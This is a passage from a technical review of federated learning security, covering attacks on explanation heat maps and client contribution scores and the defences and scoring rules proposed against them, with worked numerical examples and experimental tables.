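Shahid and Mehboob measured a similar difference with no attacker present. They trained the deepfake detector on pooled data and then with five honest clients, varying how uneven the clients' data was. With even or moderately uneven data, the most highlighted fifth of the picture overlapped by about 68 to 71 per cent between the pooled and federated models. Riya and colleagues found an overlap of 61 to 71 per cent when 10 per cent of clients were malicious. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attack by a tenth of the clients could pass for ordinary variation.

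With extremely uneven data, the overlap fell to about 23 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. The detector's accuracy also fell, from 97.3 per cent with pooled data to 78.4 per cent, which would give a server another reason for concern.

Shahid and Mehboob also tested whether the maps were faithful, meaning that the highlighted regions drove the prediction. They masked the highlighted pixels in ten steps, starting with the most important, and measured the average fall in the model's confidence. The fall was 0.07 for the pooled model, 0.17 for the federated model with nearly even data and about zero with extremely uneven data. Honest federated training can therefore make maps more or less faithful than pooled training does.

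Riya and colleagues did not run a masking test, which would help to show whether their attack damages the model or its explanations. If masking the newly highlighted regions lowers the model's confidence, the maps are accurate and the model has come to rely on the wrong features. If masking them makes no difference, the maps no longer reflect the model's behaviour and will mislead a reviewer who trusts them.

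### Corrupting the explanations that clients report

In some systems, clients calculate explanations on their own data and the server combines them into a global one. A malicious client can send a false explanation without tampering with the model. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) assumes that malicious clients know how the system calculates and combines explanations but cannot see what the others send. These clients may train on examples that inflate the importance of chosen features, or alter the explanations they send. In the experiments, they overstated the importance of a fixed target whatever their data showed, while keeping their training loss within a tolerance.

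The proposed countermeasure, xFedAlign, limits what each client can contribute. Each client trains a small stand-in model to imitate the main one and uses it to estimate how important each feature is for each class. The client keeps only the top features (128 of the 784 pixels on MNIST), scales their values down if the norm exceeds a limit, rounds them, adds a little noise and sends them to the server. The server takes the median for each feature and sends the result back, and the clients adjust their stand-in models towards it. The values sent add about 2.9 kilobytes per client per round on MNIST, and the model's accuracy matched that of FedAvg.

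Suppose eight clients report the importance of one pixel. Seven honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and one malicious client sends 0.5. The average is 0.066, which could put the pixel among the most important, but the median is 0. With three malicious clients and honest values of 0, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the median rises to 0.015, between the two highest honest values, even though the malicious clients are still a minority.

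The table shows what percentage of the 128 most important pixels changed under attack on MNIST. The simpler methods were standard FedAvg with explanations calculated afterwards, separate explanations from each client, a plain average of the clients' explanations, and a model simple enough to interpret directly.

| Malicious clients | Four simpler methods | xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0 |
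| 20% | 38.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 38.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 38.3 | 38.3 |

The simpler methods had failed by the time attackers made up 20 per cent. xFedAlign withstood that share, but had lost much of its advantage at 30 per cent and all of it at 40. The paper's headline comparison, 12 per cent of pixels changed against 23, averages over all these levels and the case with no attack, so it does not show the failure at 40 per cent. All four simpler methods also stopped at exactly 49 changed pixels out of 128 however many attackers there were, which suggests that the design of the attack set the limit.

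The poisoning tests used only MNIST and eight clients. Neither 10 nor 20 per cent of eight is a whole number, so it is unclear how many clients were malicious in each row. Wasif and colleagues also have clients send their reports through secure aggregation, which would hide the individual values needed to compute the median.

xFedAlign probably would not stop the recolouring attack, because that attack changes the model itself. The honest clients' stand-in models would imitate the poisoned model and report its shifted explanations accurately, and the median would preserve them.

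### Whether the defences would notice

Riya and colleagues tested the recolouring attack against three robust aggregation rules. Under plain averaging, SSIM was 0.55 and peak overlap was 41 per cent. Under the trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust, SSIM was 0.66 to 0.67 and overlap was 58 to 59 per cent. The three rules reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The tests did not measure whether any rule could identify the malicious clients.

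Other update-inspecting defences would probably also have trouble detecting recolouring, though no one appears to have tested them against it. A recolouring client trains on real pictures with correct labels, so its update should resemble that of an honest client with an unusual camera. Its model predicts correctly, so the client should pass a loss check and could earn an ordinary contribution score. FLDetector would probably miss the attack, as it misses other data poisoning.

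Heat-map detectors such as LayerCAM-AE look more promising because they examine the signal that the attack changes. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested LayerCAM-AE with 21 honest clients and three attackers. With a ResNet-50 network, it caught every attacker and raised no false alarms on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with both IID and non-IID data. Multi-Krum caught 7 to 8 per cent of the malicious updates, fewer than random guessing would. But those attackers were trying to lower accuracy, not alter explanations.

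A large group of attackers could hide from such a detector, which flags a client if the error in rebuilding its map exceeds the average by more than a set number of standard deviations, c. Suppose a share m of the clients are malicious and have equal errors, while the honest clients' errors are all zero. The detector flags the malicious clients only if

c < √((1 − m) / m)

With three attackers among 24 clients, the threshold c can be as high as 2.6 and still flag them. With 30 per cent malicious clients, about the share at which recolouring did serious damage, c must be below 1.5, and with 50 per cent, below 1. A threshold that low would also flag many honest clients when their errors vary. Because the detector trains on the attackers' maps too, it would learn to reconstruct those maps better as the number of attackers grew.

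The gradual drift also makes attackers harder to detect. The detector compares clients within a round, and all of them start from the same global model. As that model's explanation maps shift, the honest clients' maps shift too. Backdoors that preserve the original explanation would be even harder to detect, although the published demonstrations of them used centrally trained models.

Riya and colleagues suggest that the server could track the global model's maps on held-out pictures each round. This could reveal a gradual drift that a comparison between clients would miss, but maps also change as an honest model learns. In Shahid and Mehboob's moderately uneven setting, the overlap with the pooled model's maps rose from about 62 to 70 per cent between rounds 5 and 10. The server would therefore need to know how much the maps normally change, which it could learn, for example, from a model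 it trained on trusted data.

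## Scoring rules designed to resist manipulation

A server can use a scoring rule that reduces the benefit of cheating, instead of inspecting updates for signs of it. Truth-Shapley and some later rules protect client-level scores directly, so Gao and colleagues, who devised latent optimisation, go too far in stating that no defence exists specifically for such scores. But the designers of these rules concentrated on false reports, flipped labels and noisy images, and none of them reports a test against latent optimisation or ACE.

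### Truth-Shapley

Zheng, Cai and colleagues designed Truth-Shapley to stop their own data overvaluation attack, in which a client cheats when the server asks it to retrain on only some of its data blocks. Truth-Shapley makes a client's total score independent of those runs by treating each client's whole dataset as a single player when it calculates the ordinary Shapley value from the retrained models. It then divides each client's total among its blocks.

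In the earlier example, client A holds blocks a₁ and a₂ and client B holds block b. The accuracy is 0.60 with A's data, 0.60 with B's and 0.80 with both, so Truth-Shapley gives each client a score of ½ × 0.60 + ½ × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40. Under the block-by-block Shapley value, A raised its score from 0.45 to 0.58 by cheating in the runs that used only one of its blocks. Under Truth-Shapley, those runs affect only how A's 0.40 is split between a₁ and a₂.

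Client A still influences the runs that use all its data, but the accuracies of those runs have positive weights in its score, so sabotage would reduce its credit. Game theorists call such a rule Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that each client expects its highest score from being honest, given its beliefs about the other clients' data and provided that they are honest too.

The guarantee also assumes that a client cannot expect a higher accuracy than it would get by training honestly on all its data. This is doubtful if the server calculates scores after training, because each client has already received the global model. When the server asks A to train alone, A could send back the global model, which has an accuracy of 0.80, instead of its own, which would have 0.60. A's score would rise to 0.50 and B's would fall to 0.30. The server could withhold the final model until it has finished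 scoring, but clients would still have the previous round's model, which would be nearly as good.

### Scores that work under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server sees only the global model before the round, M₀, and after it, M. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026), the server gives every client the test set. Client i knows its own weighted update Uᵢ, so it can build the model with only its update, M₀ + Uᵢ, and the model with every update except its own, M − Uᵢ. Each client tests its two models and reports the results.

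A leave-one-out score calculated this way is a self-assessment that the server cannot check. The paper's Fair-Private score is also a self-assessment, but uses more information. It averages the leave-one-out score and the gain from adding the client's update to the starting model:

αᵢ = ½ [v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)] + ½ [v(M₀ + Uᵢ) − v(M₀)]

The server then rescales these credits so that they add up to v(M).

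The Everybody-Else score leaves out the client's evaluation of itself. Each client j reports how much the other clients add to its own update, plus how much they achieve without it:

rⱼ = [v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] + [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)]

Client i's score is proportional to the sum of the other clients' reports. These reports measure the effect of groups being absent or present, and every measurement gives information about i because i belongs to all of those groups.

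Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which adding client A never changes the model's value, which is 1 with B alone, 2 with C alone and 3 with both. Suppose A falsely reports that the model is worth 3 with A's update alone and 0 without it. The table shows the effect of this false report.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair-Private, all honest | 0 | 1 | 2 |
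| Fair-Private, A lies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everybody-Else, all honest | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Everybody-Else, A lies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Everybody-Else prevents A from raising its own score directly, since A's report never enters the sum for A. A's false report still raises its score because it lowers the sums for B and C, and the server then rescales all three scores to a fixed total. The paper acknowledges that a client can understate its report to reduce the others' scores, but its formal definition of manipulation resistance covers only direct changes to a client's own score.

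The protection improves as the number of clients grows. Suppose ten clients' honest Fair-Private credits add up to the whole gain and one client contributes nothing. The same lie would raise that client's share from 0 to 0.50 under Fair-Private, but only from 0.099 to 0.111 under Everybody-Else.

But Everybody-Else hardly distinguishes between honest clients. With ten clients and $1 million to divide, a client that contributed nothing would receive about $99,000, and one that contributed everything would receive $111,000. Subtracting the lowest score from every score would widen these gaps, but clients could then gain by lying again. In the three-client example, lying would raise A's share from zero to two thirds.

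The two rules are in fact closely related. Adding the formulas gives

rⱼ = 2[v(M) − v(M₀)] − 2αⱼ

so a client's sum under Everybody-Else is twice its Fair-Private credit plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Both rules therefore rank the clients in the same order whenever the rescaling factors are positive. A client with a low credit also has a large rⱼ, which gives the weakest client the most influence over the others' scores. In a test with six clients on brain scans, one client supplied 27 to 31 per cent of every other client's score, while an equal share would have been 20 per cent.

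### How well the private scores match Shapley values

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested their rules on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, with nine clients and uneven data, and repeated each experiment ten times. They scored the clients in the tenth round and compared the rankings with Shapley values from full retraining. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

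| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC2019) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue images (PatchChameleon) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Both new rules clearly beat leave-one-out. They need only two tests per client, while an exact per-round Shapley calculation for nine clients would need 512 tests in total. Their agreement with the per-round Shapley value weakened as the number of clients grew. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.96 with six clients to 0.86 with 15 for Everybody-Else, and from 0.79 to 0.43 for leave-one-out.

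The researchers subtracted the lowest score and divided by the mean before measuring how far apart the scores themselves were. This hides the narrow range of Everybody-Else, which matters a great deal if the scores set payments.

They also tested whether the rules expose a client that flips labels. On both datasets, the attacker received the lowest score nearly as often under the new rules as under the per-round Shapley value, and more often than under leave-one-out or cosine similarity. The label-flipping clients reported their results honestly, so the test does not cover false reports.

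The threat model assumes that clients train honestly, do not collude and cheat only when reporting scores. It does not cover imitation or synthetic data. Sharing the test set also gives every client the validation data that Self Improvement requires. After each round, a client can subtract its own update from the total to find the others' combined update, which would help it predict their next one.

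### Scoring groups of clients

A server can avoid relying on clients' self-reports by running secure aggregation on several overlapping groups of clients and testing each group's model itself. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines two earlier methods of this kind. FedGT uses a decoding algorithm to infer which clients are malicious from the groups' results. Quality Inference gives clients points according to whether their group did better or worse than another.

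Suppose five clients form the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}, and client 2 has flipped its labels. The second group's model is worse than the other two, which are equally good. If each comparison gives one point to every member of the better group and takes one from every member of the worse group, clients 1 to 5 score 2, −2, 1, 0 and −1. Client 2 comes last, but client 5 also ends with a negative score although it did nothing wrong. The method therefore repeats the comparisons over many rounds with different groups.

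The experiments had 15 clients, 20 rounds and up to seven attackers that shifted every label by one class. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs with non-IID data. The cosine method has access to each client's update, so it offers no privacy without further encryption.

| Attackers | CIFAR-10: Quality Inference | CIFAR-10: FedGT | CIFAR-10: cosine | Skin lesions: Quality Inference | Skin lesions: FedGT | Skin lesions: cosine |
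|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Quality Inference was the most reliable when many clients were malicious, but its results varied greatly from run to run with a single attacker on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.36).

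Xhemrishi and colleagues also gave each client a different amount of label noise and compared the scores with the true noise levels. On non-IID data, Quality Inference had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on skin lesions, compared with 0.61 and 0.58 for leave-one-out. On IID data, leave-one-out ranked the clients better, at 0.996 compared with 0.94. FedGT scored clients poorly in every setting, which suggests that a method that detects attackers well is not necessarily a fair basis for payment.

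Group scoring avoids the false reports that threaten Fair-Private because clients report nothing about their own quality, but it gives up some privacy. The groups do not reveal any single client's model within a round. Late in training, though, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so a server might combine several rounds' groups to isolate one client's model. The designers leave this problem open.

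### Filters followed by trust scores

Che and colleagues designed Secure-CHG to protect both the model and the scores. Each client sends its update, its last-layer gradient and its training loss (called "hardness"). Early in training, the server drops any update that points away from the average. It then compares the last-layer gradients and drops the least typical quarter of the remaining clients, using a record of past rounds to smooth out chance differences.

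Once the loss improves less than half as fast as in recent rounds, the server stops filtering and relies on a contribution score. For each client it multiplies the last-layer gradient by the reported loss to obtain a vector x. A group S has the value

U(S) = ‖x̄‖² − ‖x̄_S − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average over all clients and x̄_S the average over the group. A closed formula gives Shapley-style scores for this value without testing any models. The server turns the scores into aggregation weights and adds a bonus or penalty for the client's reputation, which is a running average of its past weights.

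Che and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The table shows percentages averaged over rounds 21 to 50.

| Defence | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 47.1 | 60.5 |
| Contribution score only | 67.3 | 52.6 |
| Filters only | 33.1 | 61.3 |
| Krum and contribution score | 20.8 | 61.3 |
| Secure-CHG | 18.8 | 60.5 |

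Using the contribution score alone worked worse than using no defence. Without early filtering, the attackers earned high scores at the start, which gave them more weight and helped them keep their advantage. A server that uses scores as weights therefore needs to protect the scores starting in the first round.

Secure-CHG also lowered a backdoor's success rate from 23.4 to 9.4 per cent, but its benefit varied on other data. On images of steel defects, it cut attack success from 40.8 to 24.9 per cent, but the median had higher overall accuracy, at 56.0 per cent against 52.4. On medical images, the attack succeeded only 9.5 per cent of the time with no defence, and Secure-CHG reduced this to 8.9.

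Besides misreporting its loss, a client could send a typical last-layer gradient with a different update in the late stage, because no step checks that the gradient the server scores comes from the update the server adds to the model. Che and colleagues suggest that future work could use cryptographic proofs to let clients show that their reported contributions are valid without revealing their data.

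### Checking the data before training

*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) checks the training examples themselves. Each client passes its examples through the model, groups the resulting feature vectors and sends the server the groups' means and covariances, with noise added for privacy. The server combines these into a global summary and sends it back. Each client then discards any example too far from that summary and trains on the rest.

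The method uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data normally vary. If a feature has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, an example with the value 13 has a squared distance of 3² / 4 = 2.25, and one with the value 20 has a squared distance of 25. With a threshold of 9, the client keeps the first and discards the second.

A dishonest client could skip this step, so the method assumes that the check and the training take place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the client cannot inspect or alter. This assumption provides most of the protection against score manipulation. It rules out ACE and false reports because the client cannot write its own update, although the client can still change its data beforehand.

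In the experiments, malicious clients added small amounts of noise to their images to make the model misclassify them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when malicious clients poisoned 30 per cent of their images. FedBary is an earlier data valuation method.

| Dataset | Clients | Malicious clients | No valuation | FedBary | Auditable valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
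| Chest X-rays | 4 | 1 | 31.9 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50 | 61.4 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 1 | 20.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 63.1 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The advantage over FedBary is small, and often no larger than the variation between runs. The third row is also hard to believe. The server picked 100 of the 10,000 clients per round, so it would pick the single malicious client about five times in 500 rounds. A client that is picked so rarely and can only alter its images should not lower the model's performance by 20 points, so the comparison with no valuation probably exaggerates the benefit.

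Kumar and colleagues leave label flipping to future work, since a correct picture with a wrong label may lie close to the global summary. They propose a consistency score for clients, based on the distance between a client's parameters and the honest average. The score is 1 if that distance is within two standard deviations of the typical distance, and 0 if it is above that range. If it is below the range, the published formula gives more than 1. For example, if the typical distance is 4 with a standard deviation of 1, a client that copied the honest average exactly would score 6/4 = 1.5, higher than every honest client.

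### Imitators and synthetic data under the new rules

The five-client example suggests how well imitation would work under the other rules. The four honest clients send (1.3, ±0.3) and (0.7, ±0.3), and the imitator sends (1, 0) without training. Suppose the previous global model is at (0, 0) and a model's value is 1 minus its squared distance from (1, 0). The table gives each client's share of the credit, assuming for Secure-CHG that all clients report the same loss and that the updates stand in for the last-layer gradients.

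| Rule | Imitator | Honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Shapley | 0 | 0.25 each |
| Fair-Private | 0.20 | 0.26 or 0.14 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.20 | 0.204 or 0.196 |
| Secure-CHG's group value | 0.235 | 0.191 each |

Truth-Shapley gives the imitator nothing because the server retrains a model for every group. When the imitator trains alone it has no one to copy, and when it joins others its copy of their average adds nothing. This result depends on the imitator not reusing the finished model. Under Fair-Private and Everybody-Else, the imitator receives exactly an equal share, even if it reports its results truthfully. Secure-CHG's group value favours vectors close to the average, which is what an imitator tries to submit. Group scoring would probably also give the imitator an ordinary number of points, because a group that contains it should improve about as much as any other.

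Synthetic data would be harder to penalise. Truth-Shapley treats whatever the client trains on as its data, so convincing synthetic examples of a missing class would earn credit in every run. Under Detect & Score, they would improve the groups the client joins. Latent optimisation also chooses images that the global model already recognises, which keeps the client's loss low and removes the warning sign that Secure-CHG checks for.

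The protected environment in the auditable method would prevent a client from tuning images against each new global model. A client could still add ordinary decoder-generated images before training starts, and would pass the distance check if those images resembled the other clients' data.
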